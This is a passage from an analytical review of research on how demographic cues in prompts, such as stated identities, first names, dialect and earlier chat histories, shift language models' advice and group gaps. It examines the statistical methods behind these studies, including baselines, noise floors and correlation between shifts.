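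Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much assuming independence can distort results. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34, while on another reading test the standard error rose by only about a tenth. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore advises researchers to base sample size on the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than the number of answers. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) uses mixed-effects models to estimate separately how much answers vary between prompts, language models and repeated runs.

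The pooled test can also be too strict. Every persona gets the same questions, so hard questions lower all groups' scores alike. But ANOVA counts the differences between easy and hard questions as noise. Miller recommends comparing scores question by question, which removes this noise.

The two errors probably affect the cues differently. Statements use the same five wordings for every group, so any effect of the wording largely cancels out when groups are compared. Conversations and names differ from group to group, so the effects of their particular features do not cancel out. A better analysis would therefore be more likely to remove asterisks from the conversations than from the statements. The lead of stated cues on group gaps looks safe for these seven models, but the reversals should be tested again with many more conversations.

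### Shifts from the uncued baseline

Weeber and colleagues report that machine-written conversations changed the answers most from the uncued baseline, followed by names in the user's message. Neither cue states a demographic attribute, so these results don't support the suggestion in their conclusion that more explicit cues change the answers more.

In moral judgement, every cue lowered accuracy compared with the baseline, by up to seven percentage points. On medical claims, accuracy fell most with names and statements in the user's message. According to the paper's results section, statements lowered accuracy for specific personas, whereas names in the user's message and machine-written conversations changed the answers most overall.

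These results are compatible with the group gaps, because a signal that shifts every group's answers equally creates no gap between them. Names in the user's message changed the answers a lot, but the average gap between groups was only 0.4 points, so the average shift must have been nearly the same for all groups. Adding "My name is …" before a question seems to change the answer mainly because it adds a sentence, and hardly because of whose name it is. The same applies to machine-written conversations. Stating one's demographics affects the answers for some groups more than others, so it produces large gaps even where it shifts the answers less overall.

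The conclusion would be right if it were about differences between demographic groups. But measuring only these differences would leave out most of the effect of adding a name to the user's message.

Weeber and colleagues suggest that names in the user's message and machine-written conversations cause large shifts because models are not used to such contexts. Their baseline has no earlier conversation, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift with machine-written conversations comes from the demographic hints and how much from having any conversation in the prompt. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* avoids this problem with its matched neutral dialogues. In its film recommendation test, hints that the user was Black or a child produced a significant shift in all five models, but hints that the user was White did so in none. Some of the shift that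 Weeber and colleagues found with machine-written conversations might disappear if the baseline were a neutral conversation, though their tasks and models were different.

### System prompt or user's message

In the experiment by Weeber and colleagues, the same statements had more effect in the user's message, where the average gap was 2.4 points, than in the system prompt, where it was 1.3. Names also had more effect in the user's message. The researchers suggest that a model may treat the statements as requests for a tailored answer, even if the attribute has nothing to do with the question.

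Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested six commercial models, a larger and a smaller one from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In their first experiment, the models wrote 200 words about each of 50 demographic groups for users from each of those same groups. A classifier scored how negative each text was. For each group described, the researchers calculated the difference between the highest and lowest scores across user groups, then averaged these differences. This average measures gaps between user groups, but it depends heavily on the most extreme texts.

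For five of the six models, the gap was larger when the identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The difference between the two positions was greatest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude wrote that centrists help to preserve economic inequality, and for a nationalist it wrote that centrists often lack courage and conviction. When the users stated these identities in their own messages, both received much the same neutral description of centrists as people who borrow ideas from left and right.

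However, the prompts differed in wording as well as position. The user's message introduced the identity only with "I am …", while the system prompt described the user and then instructed the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that follows this instruction will slant its answers towards the views of a user described as a socialist or a nationalist. Some models took on the identity themselves and opened with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition". When the system prompt described the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro began its answer about organ transplants with "A'ight, so we talkin' 'bout organ transplants".

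The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of position from that of the instruction. GPT-4o mini, the only model that both studies tested, was the exception in the 2025 study. Its gap was nearly the same in both positions (a difference of −0.003, compared with 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), despite the extra instruction in the system prompt. The studies may thus disagree because they used different instructions, models and tasks. The 2026 study is better evidence about position alone, because its wordings are nearly the same in both places. Tonneau and colleagues avoid the issue for names and statements by putting both in the same memory-style line.

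In their second experiment, Neumann and colleagues had the models rank four cases by priority, such as four patients waiting for an organ, in each of 40 scenarios. They compared the rankings with those for a user without a stated identity. The two positions moved the rankings away from this baseline by similar amounts, although the system prompt had a somewhat larger effect in five of the six models. The rankings also differed between the two positions. Two cues can therefore produce shifts of similar size and still lead to different decisions.

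The study also included indirect cues, which described the user's tastes, habits and values without naming the group. In the first experiment, statements had a stronger influence than indirect cues. In the second, indirect cues moved the rankings further from the baseline than statements did in all models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This resembles the 2026 study, where statements produced the largest group gaps but not the largest shifts. The parallel is only suggestive, because the two experiments differed in task as well as measure. The indirect cues were also longer than the statements, so part of their larger shift may come from the extra text.

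## Labels, names, dialect and past chats: the comparison by Tonneau and colleagues

Weeber and colleagues correlated the models' answers under different cues and found values between 0.91 and 0.96. At about the same time, Tonneau and colleagues correlated the shifts in answers that each cue produced and found much weaker agreement, with an average correlation of 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. To try to explain why cues differ, they also asked the models to guess each user's race.

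### A thousand versions of each question

The study uses 14,440 questions, of which 4,440 are about health, 5,000 about legal rights and 5,000 about what salary to ask for. They follow the templates of the Sociolinguistic Bias Benchmark, which also supplied the medical, legal and salary questions for Weeber and colleagues. A health question, for example, joins a symptom and its duration to a question about seeking care. The models had to answer yes or no, or give a number. Each question has 1,025 versions:

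| Cue | What the prompt contains | Versions per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | The question alone | 1 |
| Statement | A line of simulated memory, such as "User is a Black male" | 23 |
| First name | The same kind of line with a name from one of three lists | 600 |
| Conversation history | An earlier chat from one of two collections | 400 |
| Dialect | The question in African American Vernacular English | 1 |

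That makes 14,440 × 1,025 = 14,801,000 prompts. The 23 statements give the user's race, gender or both, sometimes with a nationality. Their wording for race varies among "Black", "Black American" and "African American".

Each of the three published name lists has 50 names for each of four groups: Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Some lists have more distinctive names than others. For Black men, one list includes Jadarius, Rayquan and Tyquan, while another includes Darnell and Jamal but also Jackson and Marcus.

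The histories are real chats by people in the United States, 50 per group from each of two collections, PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset. Many participants in the Community Alignment Dataset started from the same prompt, so the researchers could choose sets of four chats, one from each group, that begin on the same topic. They could match the PRISM chats only on features such as the number of turns. Fifty chats per group is still a much firmer basis than the five per persona in the other study.

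GPT-5-nano translated the 546 building blocks of the questions into the dialect. A native speaker checked every translation and corrected two. White users have no dialect version, so the researchers compare the dialect questions with the originals in standard English.

The researchers tested three models: Meta's LLaMA-3.1 8B, the small open model OLMo2-7B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. They switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning to save money. The two open models answered every question three times, and GPT-5.2 answered each one once. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, and the researchers used GPT-5.2 through its programming interface, which may behave differently from the ChatGPT app.

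### Correlating shifts instead of answers

Tonneau and colleagues measured whether two cues shifted the answers to the same questions in the same direction and to a similar degree:

| Cues compared | Average correlation of the shifts |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names | about 0.99 |
| Names and statements | 0.84 |
| Histories and the other cues | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and the other cues | 0.49 |

A correlation of 0.49 means the shifts under one cue account for about 24% of the variation in the shifts under the other (0.49²). For names and statements, the share is about 70%.

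The study by Weeber and colleagues did not necessarily find more agreement between cues, because its correlations also include the differences between questions. We can write the answer under a cue as the uncued answer plus a shift. Suppose that the uncued share of "yes" answers varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, that each of two cues adds shifts with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the shifts are unrelated to the uncued answers. If the shifts under the two cues have a correlation of *r*, the answers have a correlation of

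(30² + 10²*r*) / (30² + 10²) = 0.9 + 0.1*r*.

In this invented example, the answers under the two cues correlate at 0.90 even if the cues affect different questions (*r* = 0 between the shifts). The range from 0.91 to 0.96 for the answers would correspond to correlations anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 for the shifts.

The same reasoning may explain why the correlations that Weeber and colleagues report differ so much between tasks. They are highest for salaries, which vary greatly from job to job, and lowest for medical claims (.73 to .90). Medical claims are scored by whether the model judged them correctly. If it is right about most claims under every cue, the differences between questions are smaller and add less to the correlation. Pooling the tasks also raises the overall correlations, because a salary in dollars always ranks above a share of "yes" answers.

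The two teams used different correlation coefficients, but this makes little difference. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, the correlation between shifts, averaged over all pairs of different cue types, is 0.62 with the ordinary (Pearson) coefficient and 0.60 with the rank coefficient that the other team used.

The advice from Miller to compare scores question by question, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also gives, relies on the same shared variation. The variance of a difference is

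Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*),

so a high covariance makes the difference more precise. Subtracting the baseline likewise removes the differences between questions and leaves the effect of the cue, which is what a study of cues needs.

Subtraction has a cost, which psychologists know from reaction-time experiments. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested people twice, three weeks apart, on tasks such as naming the colour in which a word appears. People who are fast in the easy condition are also fast in the hard one, so subtracting one time from the other removes most of the variation between people. Measurement error then makes up a larger part of what remains, and the difference is usually less reliable than the two times from which it comes. Error in turn weakens correlations, according to a formula that Charles Spearman published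 in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *A* × reliability of *B*).

A reliability of 1 means a measure has no noise. The formula matters most for the dialect result because each question has only one dialect version, which the open models answered three times and GPT-5.2 once, while the shift for names averages over dozens of names per group. If the dialect shifts had a reliability of 0.5 and the other shifts a reliability of 1, a true correlation of 0.70 would appear as 0.49. Dialect might then agree with the other cues about as well as histories do. But the reliability of 0.5 is only a guess, and subtracting the same uncued answer from both cued answers has the opposite effect, raising the correlation.

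Noise is a less likely explanation for the correlation of 0.7 between chat histories and other cues. Tonneau and colleagues recalculated the correlations within one type of cue, such as between two name lists or between the two collections of chats, separately for each run of the open models. The average was 0.97 for LLaMA and 0.99 for OLMo2, and averages this high are possible only if the two chat collections agree closely. Because two unrelated sets of chats changed much the same answers, the shifts probably come mainly from having an earlier conversation in the prompt, whoever wrote it.

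Names and statements may correlate for a similar reason. Both put a short line of simulated memory before the question, and if the line itself changes a model's answers, they will change in both cases. The correlation of 0.84 therefore does not show that a name and a statement give the model the same information about the user. Correlating the group gaps for each question would test that.

### Group gaps of a few percent

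Tonneau and colleagues express a group gap as a ratio. They divide the share of "yes" answers, or the average salary, for Black users by the figure for White users, so a ratio of 1 means that both groups fare the same. They do the same for women and men. With names and histories, the ratios mostly stay close to 1. With statements and dialect, they often don't. The table shows the lowest and highest ratio that any cue produced:

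| Task | Model | Black ÷ White | Female ÷ male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | GPT-5.2 | 0.993 to 1.077 | 0.985 to 1.001 |
| Health | LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.983 to 1.025 | 0.977 to 1.007 |
| Health | OLMo2-7B | 1.001 to 1.075 | 0.994 to 1.007 |
| Legal | GPT-5.2 | 0.959 to 1.024 | 0.989 to 1.019 |
| Legal | LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.950 to 1.000 | 0.990 to 1.032 |
| Legal | OLMo2-7B | 0.984 to 1.063 | 1.003 to 1.046 |
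| Salary | GPT-5.2 | 0.999 to 1.018 | 0.999 to 1.007 |
| Salary | LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.994 to 1.015 | 0.976 to 1.007 |
| Salary | OLMo2-7B | 0.920 to 1.006 | 0.976 to 1.004 |

The largest gap is 8%, in OLMo2's salary advice. That matters to the person concerned, since it would cut a suggested salary of $85,000 by $6,800. Even the extreme ratios are usually within a few percent of 1, though, and some of the smaller gaps may be noise. For example, OLMo2's average Black-to-White ratio is 1.012, with a standard deviation of 0.015 across the three runs.

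Which group appears to do better often depends on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues give opposite results for race, and the same is true of gender. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, for instance, Black users appear to get more favourable answers with some cues and less favourable answers with others, even though the questions are the same.

However, the criterion for a reversal is lenient. Two cues count as pointing in opposite directions if their ratios are on opposite sides of 1 and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, even if one of the ratios doesn't differ reliably from 1. LLaMA's legal advice counts as a reversal on race although its ratios run from 0.950 to 1.000, and the higher one shows no difference to three decimal places. Only three of the nine ranges for race extend at least 1% both below and above 1: those for LLaMA's health advice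 and for the legal advice of GPT-5.2 and OLMo2.

The researchers also worked out how often a study with a single cue would reach an unusual conclusion. They classified each result as better for one group, better for the other, or no difference, and compared this verdict with the most common one for the same task and model. A single cue gave a different verdict in 32.4% of cases for race (23 of 71) and 22.6% for gender (14 of 62). These figures include cases where one cue shows a small gap and the others show none, so the rate of outright contradictions must be lower. However, the most common verdict is not always well supported. For race in GPT-5.2's health advice and OLMo2's legal advice, only three of the eight cues gave it.

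The dialect results are not directly comparable with the name results. With a name, both groups get a line of simulated memory, and any effect of the line itself cancels out in the ratio. With dialect, the White user's question is the baseline and only the Black user's question differs from it, so the "group gap" is a shift from the baseline. It includes any effect of non-standard grammar or spelling, whether or not the model associates them with Black speakers. This difference in design could partly explain why dialect departs from parity more often than names do. A fairer test would give White users a dialect too, such as a regional one, but the result would then depend on which dialect the researchers chose.

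Average answers in this study varied widely between conditions, even where the gaps between groups were small. When Tonneau and colleagues reran a sample of prompts on GPT-5.2, its average rate of "yes" answers to health questions ranged from 72% to 92% across the eight conditions (seven cues and no cue). The rate for legal questions ranged from 27% to 38%, and the average salary from $81,700 to $93,600. Repeating the same prompts changed these averages far less, with standard deviations of at most 1.3 points, 2.1 points and $676. The sample had only 150 prompts per task and condition, so the choice of questions may have widened the ranges somewhat. Still, the form of the cue seems to have affected GPT-5.2's health advice more than the race it signalled, since no cue gave a racial gap of more than 8% in that advice.

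The two comparisons agree well on group gaps. In both, statements produce larger gaps than names or real conversations, and the direction of a gap can depend on the cue. Names and statements also resemble each other more than either resembles a conversation history. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two unrelated studies, because both use the PRISM chats, LLaMA-3.1 8B and the same source for many of their questions. But Tonneau and colleagues also found the pattern in GPT-5.2, which is newer than all seven models in the other study, and they used ten times as many PRISM chats per group.

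### Guessing the user's race

Both teams suspect that models don't connect an indirect cue with the group as they do a statement. Tonneau and colleagues tested this by measuring inference rates. Their instructions told the models that most of the prompts contained demographic cues, and allowed "Unknown" only if there was no signal whatsoever. The table gives the inference rate for Black users, in percent:

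| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Names, most distinctive list | 11.2 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| Names, other two lists | 4.7 and 4.7 | 0.0 and 0.0 | 8.6 and 11.9 |
| History, PRISM | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| History, Community Alignment Dataset | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

LLaMA answered "White" in nearly every case unless the prompt stated the user's race. It therefore identified at least 98% of White users correctly whichever cue the prompt contained, but it could have done so by answering "White" every time.

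These recognition rates fit the group gaps fairly well. Models nearly always recognise a stated race, and statements often produce gaps. They almost never name a person's race from an earlier chat, and chat histories produce hardly any gaps. The rates fit the shifts much less well. GPT-5.2 recognised race about four times as often from the most distinctive Black names as from those on the list with the lowest rate, yet the shifts under different name lists correlate at about 0.99. If recognising race were the main cause of the shifts, they should have differed more between lists.

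A model may hold information about a user's demographics even when its inference rate is low. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, looked for this information in the numbers that four open models compute while reading a prompt. They trained simple classifiers on 2,500 artificial messages in which users stated their race, gender and class, then applied them to users who gave only a name. For the French model Magistral, when one surname was mostly Black in the US census and another mostly White, the race classifier ranked the two correctly 98.4% of the time.

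A score like this is compatible with an inference rate of 5% or 10%, because the classifier only has to rank one name above another. A model that must answer "Black" or "White" can favour "White" so strongly that few names change its answer. One of the four models is OLMo2-1B, a smaller relative of the model that never answered "Black" for a name. The evidence is indirect, though, because Tonneau and colleagues used first names, which may indicate race less clearly than surnames chosen for the purpose.

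Examining a model's internal activations makes less difference with real conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model than LLaMA or OLMo2, to infer users' demographics from their PRISM chats. It scored 68.4 out of 100 on ethnicity, while always naming the largest group would have scored 73.2. Classifiers trained on the internal activations of LLaMA-3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B usually did better than guessing but still performed poorly. The topic of a chat predicted the model's later advice much better than the user's demographics did.

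### Does the guess drive the answer?

Tonneau and colleagues propose that a cue can affect an answer in two ways. It can make the model associate the user with a group, which changes the answer, or it can bring other features with it, such as longer sentences or different grammar, which change the answer directly. A name that the model doesn't associate with any race could then affect the answer only in the second way.

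To separate the two, they ran a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with the answer while the others stay the same. The factors were the race that the model guessed, the race that the cue was meant to signal, and the readability of the prompt. The measure of readability was the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. The regression compares only versions of the same question. The table shows the difference in "yes" answers, in percentage points, or in salary between Black and White:

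| Task | Model | Race the model guessed | Race the cue was meant to signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | LLaMA-3.1 8B | +5.0 | +0.4 |
| Health | OLMo2-7B | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Health | GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | +1.3 |
| Legal | LLaMA-3.1 8B | +4.2 | −1.5 |
| Legal | OLMo2-7B | +4.8 | +0.2 |
| Legal | GPT-5.2 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Salary | LLaMA-3.1 8B | +$427 | +$164 |
| Salary | OLMo2-7B | +$339 | +$150 |
| Salary | GPT-5.2 | +$1,239 | +$238 |

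Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the answers follow the model's own guess of the user's race more closely than the intended race. This is true of LLaMA and OLMo2 in all three tasks, but not of GPT-5.2 in health and legal advice, where the guessed race has no significant effect and the intended race has a small one.

These factors explain very little of the variation in the answers. For LLaMA, guessed and intended race together explain 0.3% of it for health questions, 0.6% for legal questions and almost nothing for salaries. Adding readability raises the figures to 4.5%, 4.8% and 0.1%. The figures are low partly because some of the variation is random sampling, which no regression could explain, and partly because LLaMA rarely guesses "Black", so even a five-point effect on the users it guesses are Black contributes little to the total. They therefore don't rule out an effect that matters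 to the people it reaches, but race and readability still leave most of the differences between prompts unexplained.

It is also hard to separate inference from wording in the regression, because it does not control for the type of cue, which strongly affects LLaMA's guesses. The published recognition rates imply that statements, which make up only 2% of the prompts, account for roughly a quarter of LLaMA's "Black" guesses, while histories, which make up 39%, account for only about 6%. Comparing users whom LLaMA takes to be Black with users whom it takes to be White therefore partly means comparing prompts that contain a line of memory with prompts that contain a whole conversation.

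Readability partly corrects for this, since histories raise the grade level by about five years and the other cues by less than two. The readability result may therefore reflect the presence of a conversation. With each extra grade, the share of "yes" answers to legal questions is 2.3 points lower for LLaMA and 3.7 points higher for OLMo2. It would be strange for harder text to have opposite effects on the two models. It seems more likely that they react differently to an earlier conversation, which makes the prompt longer as well as harder to read.

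The estimates for guessed race change a lot as the researchers control for other factors. In OLMo2's legal advice, the effect of a "Black" guess is −1.7 points before they control for readability and +4.8 points afterwards. In LLaMA's legal advice, it falls from 9.4 to 4.2 points. When they also control for the prompt's length, vocabulary, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness, it falls to 0.4 points and is no longer significant. The effect in LLaMA's health advice is more stable and remains at 4.1 points. For GPT-5.2, none of the three effects is significant in this extended analysis.

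Looking at a single type of cue would be cleaner. Names are the obvious choice, because the prompts then differ in only one word and the model guesses "Black" for some names but not for others. Tonneau and colleagues ran such an analysis for dialect. LLaMA suggested salaries $11,057 lower when it guessed that the dialect speaker was Black, while GPT-5.2 suggested salaries $6,214 higher when it made that guess. But each question has only one dialect version, so this analysis compares different questions rather than versions of the same one. The questions name different jobs and cities, which affect salaries and could easily affect the guess as well, so the dollar figures are weak evidence about the effect of race.

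OLMo2 provides the clearest evidence that a cue can change a model's answers even when the model does not name a group. It never identified a dialect speaker as Black, an inference rate of zero, but its answers still changed when the questions were in dialect. The unfamiliar wording may have caused the change, or OLMo2 may associate the dialect with certain kinds of people without ever answering "Black" when asked.

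The second explanation is plausible because recognising a group and applying a stereotype can be separate processes inside a model. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off internal features of Google's Gemma-2-9B that contributed to stereotypes about professions. The race and gender stereotypes became weaker, but the model recognised the demographics behind names as well as before. If stereotyping can change while recognition stays the same, a test of recognition doesn't reliably measure stereotyping. They tested only one model and did not test dialect, so their experiment shows only that such a separation is possible.

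*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* measures how much a model's internal activations differ between a dialogue with planted hints and its matched neutral version, instead of asking the model to guess the user's demographics. The more the activations differed, the more the film recommendations changed, with a correlation of up to 0.87. For hints that the user was Black, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.82 in all five models. Removing the difference from the activations could suppress the change in recommendations, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. The hints therefore affected the answers even though no user stated an identity. But the difference in activations may reflect the content of the hints rather than a conclusion about the user. After a mention of Kwanzaa, for example, a model could recommend different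 films without inferring the user's race.

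## What counts as an answer without a cue

Tonneau and colleagues asked every question in 1,024 versions with a cue and one without. Weeber and colleagues used 300 versions with a cue and one without. Both teams measured every shift against the single uncued baseline. If the few answers to that version happen to come out high, every cue will seem to lower the answers.

The obvious baseline is the question alone. Besides leaving out the user's identity, it is shorter than a prompt with a cue and follows no earlier conversation, and the model may still answer as if the user belonged to a particular group. Other baselines address some of these differences.

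### Signed and absolute shifts

For a question *q*, write *y*(*q*, cue) for the average answer with a cue and *y*(*q*, none) for the average answer without one, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The shift for that question is

*d*(*q*) = *y*(*q*, cue) − *y*(*q*, none).

Over *Q* questions, there are two ways to average it:

signed average = (1/*Q*) Σ *d*(*q*)

absolute average = (1/*Q*) Σ |*d*(*q*)|

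The signed average shows whether a cue makes a model more cautious or more generous overall, while the absolute average shows how much a typical answer changes in either direction.

Opposite shifts can cancel out between groups as well as between questions. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open-weight models rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text is, with and without an instruction to judge it as a member of a stated group. They gave the shift a direction by comparing both ratings with those of real people in the group:

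Δ*s* = *s*(*p*(cue), *q*) − *s*(*p*(none), *q*).

*p* is the model's distribution of ratings on a five-point scale, *q* is the group's distribution, and *s* is the similarity between the two, from 0 to 1. A positive Δ*s* means that stating the identity brought the model's ratings closer to the group's. For models trained to follow instructions, the average Δ*s* across all groups was small only because the ratings moved towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, and these changes offset each other.

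Absolute measures avoid this cancellation, but they also stop random differences between answers from cancelling, so the absolute average is above zero even when the cue has no effect. The same is true of the flip rate in *The Personalization Trap*, the share of answers that change when a user profile is added.

### The noise floor with three baseline answers

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a medical question 80% of the time, with or without a cue in the prompt, and a researcher collects three answers without a cue. All three will be "yes" in 51% of cases, two in 38%, one in 10% and none in 1%. The measured baseline will be 100%, 67%, 33% or 0%, so it can't match the true 80%. Taking the majority answer would still give "no" about one time in ten.

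The table shows the average absolute shift that the researcher would find for this question, although the true shift is zero:

| Answers without a cue | Answers with a cue | Average absolute shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32 |
| 3 | 3 | 23 |
| 3 | 15 | 21 |
| 3 | unlimited | 20 |
| 15 | 15 | 11 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.5 |

If the baseline has only three answers, collecting more answers with the cue hardly helps. Adding answers without the cue helps a great deal, and it takes little extra work because every cue in the study can be compared with the same baseline.

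For each question, Weeber and colleagues have three answers without a cue and 15 for each combination of cue and persona. In the example, the shift for a single question would have a standard deviation of 25 points, so it means little on its own. The signed average over 500 such questions is much more reliable, with a standard deviation of about one point. The fall of up to seven points that they found in the accuracy of moral judgements is therefore far too large to be noise.

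*The Personalization Trap* uses less data for its baseline. Its test of emotional understanding had 33 questions, after the removal of nine that might depend on the user's background, so each question was worth three percentage points. For 13 of the 15 models, the score without a user profile matches a whole number of correct answers out of 33, which suggests a single run. DeepSeek-V3 scored 69.7% without a profile and 69.0% with the profile of an advantaged user. The paper marks this difference as significant, but one different answer in the baseline run would have changed the baseline by four times as much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 90.9% to 80.1%, a difference of more than three questions, which is harder to attribute to chance.

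The direct way to measure the noise floor is to ask the bare question again and treat the second batch of answers as if it had a cue. A real effect should be larger than the difference between the two batches. Occhipinti and colleagues avoid sampling by reading the probability that the model gives to each of the five ratings. This works only if the answer is a single letter and the researcher can see the probabilities, and researchers can learn little from it about the longer answers that users normally get.

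### How a shared baseline makes cues look alike

A noisy baseline also makes the measured shifts from two cues correlate across many questions, even if neither cue has any effect. When a bare question happens to get too many "yes" answers, both cues will seem to lower the count by about the same amount, and when it gets too few, both will seem to raise it.

We can work out how strongly. The calculation is this reference's own, not one that Tonneau and colleagues report. Let every answer equal the question's true average plus random noise with variance σ². Assume that the noise is independent from one answer to the next and equally large with and without a cue. The researcher averages *n*_c answers per question for each cue and *n*_b answers for the baseline. Each shift then has the variance

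σ²/*n*_c + σ²/*n*_b.

Both shifts contain the same baseline error, so their covariance is σ²/*n*_b. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

*r* = (σ²/*n*_b) / (σ²/*n*_c + σ²/*n*_b) = *n*_c / (*n*_c + *n*_b).

Each name list has 100 names per race, and the models answered the bare question once in each run. If the names had no effect, the expected correlation between two lists would be 100/101, or about 0.99. Tonneau and colleagues report this figure.

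If two cues have different numbers of versions, *n*₁ and *n*₂, the formula becomes

*r* = 1 / √((1 + *n*_b/*n*₁)(1 + *n*_b/*n*₂)).

There are 100 names and 100 histories per race in each source, 11 statements for Black users, 8 for White users, and one dialect version. The predictions for cues that do nothing are:

| Shifts compared | Predicted if no cue has an effect | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Two lists of names | 0.99 | 0.99 |
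| Two collections of histories | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Names and histories | 0.99 | about 0.7 |
| Names and statements | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Dialect and the other cues | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, names | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Black and White users, statements | 0.90 | 0.89 |

A correlation of 0.99 between name lists would also appear if names changed the same answers every time, so the figure can't distinguish the two cases. It also can't show that a list of highly distinctive names works the same way as a list of ambiguous ones.

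If names and histories had no effect, shared noise would make their shifts agree almost perfectly. Where the reported correlation is well below this prediction, at least one of them must have effects that the other lacks. This strengthens the study's main conclusion that different cues change different answers.

Tonneau and colleagues take the lower correlation for statements in the last row as a sign that models separate Black from White users more when the prompt states their race. But noise alone would produce almost the same value, because there are only 11 and 8 statements to average. The average gap between the groups is better evidence for their claim. It is often larger with statements, and it avoids this problem because the baseline cancels out.

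The researchers considered whether their correlations might be inflated, and reply that the shifts vary a good deal between questions, with a standard deviation of at least 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. But baseline noise alone could produce a spread this large, because GPT-5.2 answered each question only once without a cue in the main experiment. When the researchers reran GPT-5.2, the standard deviation between runs of its average over 150 health questions was up to 0.013. Multiplying by √150 gives up to 0.16 for a single answer, and the same calculation gives up to 0.26 for legal questions.

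Subtracting a different batch of bare answers for each cue would fix this problem. Ten bare answers for each of the seven cues would have added about 7% to the number of prompts. Enlarging a single shared batch works less well, because even with 100 bare answers and 100 names, cues with no effect would still correlate at 0.5. Weeber and colleagues avoid the problem by correlating the answers themselves, without first subtracting the baseline.

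### Length and tone

Repeated sampling makes the baseline more precise, but it does nothing about the other ways in which a cued prompt differs from a bare one. Tonneau and colleagues measured several of them. They count a word as any string between two spaces, and variety is the number of different words divided by the total:

| Prompt | Words | Variety | Sentiment (−1 to 1) | Politeness score |
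|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 42 | 0.85 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Dialect | 42 | 0.86 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| First name | 48 | 0.83 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Statement | 49 | 0.82 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| History, PRISM | 182 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| History, Community Alignment Dataset | 288 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Adding a name or a statement lengthens the prompt by six or seven words and doesn't change its tone. Adding a conversation history makes the prompt four to seven times as long and changes its tone from slightly negative to very positive, largely because the history includes the chatbot's friendly replies. The sentiment scores exaggerate this change somewhat, because the measure adds up the emotional words before scaling the total to between −1 and 1, so a long, mildly cheerful text scores close to 1.

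A question with no cue is similar in length to one that includes the user's name or a statement of their demographics. It is a poor match for a question that follows a conversation history, where a better baseline would be a conversation of 140 to 250 words that doesn't hint at the user's identity.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of text matters. The researchers tested 14 models to see whether information about a user makes them agree with claims they should correct. Putting a user profile directly before the question raised this agreement by 7.0 percentage points. A long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly, so length does not explain the rise. An earlier conversation also raised it, even when that conversation belonged to a different persona.

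The last result makes it harder to say which text is neutral. If the baseline is the analytical text, the whole effect of a conversation seems to come from the person in it. Using someone else's conversation as the baseline shows that part of the effect comes from having any personal conversation in the prompt. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only the second isolates the effect of this particular user's identity. The 7.0 points don't estimate the effect of stating one's age or race, because the profiles and conversations were machine-written and contained much more than demographics.

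Two other studies also used neutral text, but they tested models playing characters rather than answering users. In *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as a financial agent with a set character. Repeating a regulatory notice at every step only slightly changed a measure of how well the agent's language fitted its character, from 66.5% to 62.7%. Repeating the character's instructions instead raised it to 87.3%. Neutral text had more influence in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). For Llama 3.3 70B, biographical facts about a character had an effect of 0.88 on the study's main measure. Questions and answers of the same length about subjects such as Antarctica had an effect of 0.33 or 0.36, about 40% as large.

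Researchers can't know in advance which of these cases applies. *The Quine Test* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves, has an unusually full set of controls: a repeat of the same condition, a run with no prompt, and unrelated texts in two styles and three lengths, from about 100 words to nearly 2,000. These texts can separate the effect of length from that of style, which a single neutral text can't do.

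### The same sentence with nothing to say

Simply stating an identity may work as a request for a tailored answer. To test for this, researchers can keep the form of the sentence but replace the identity with something irrelevant, which they call a placebo.

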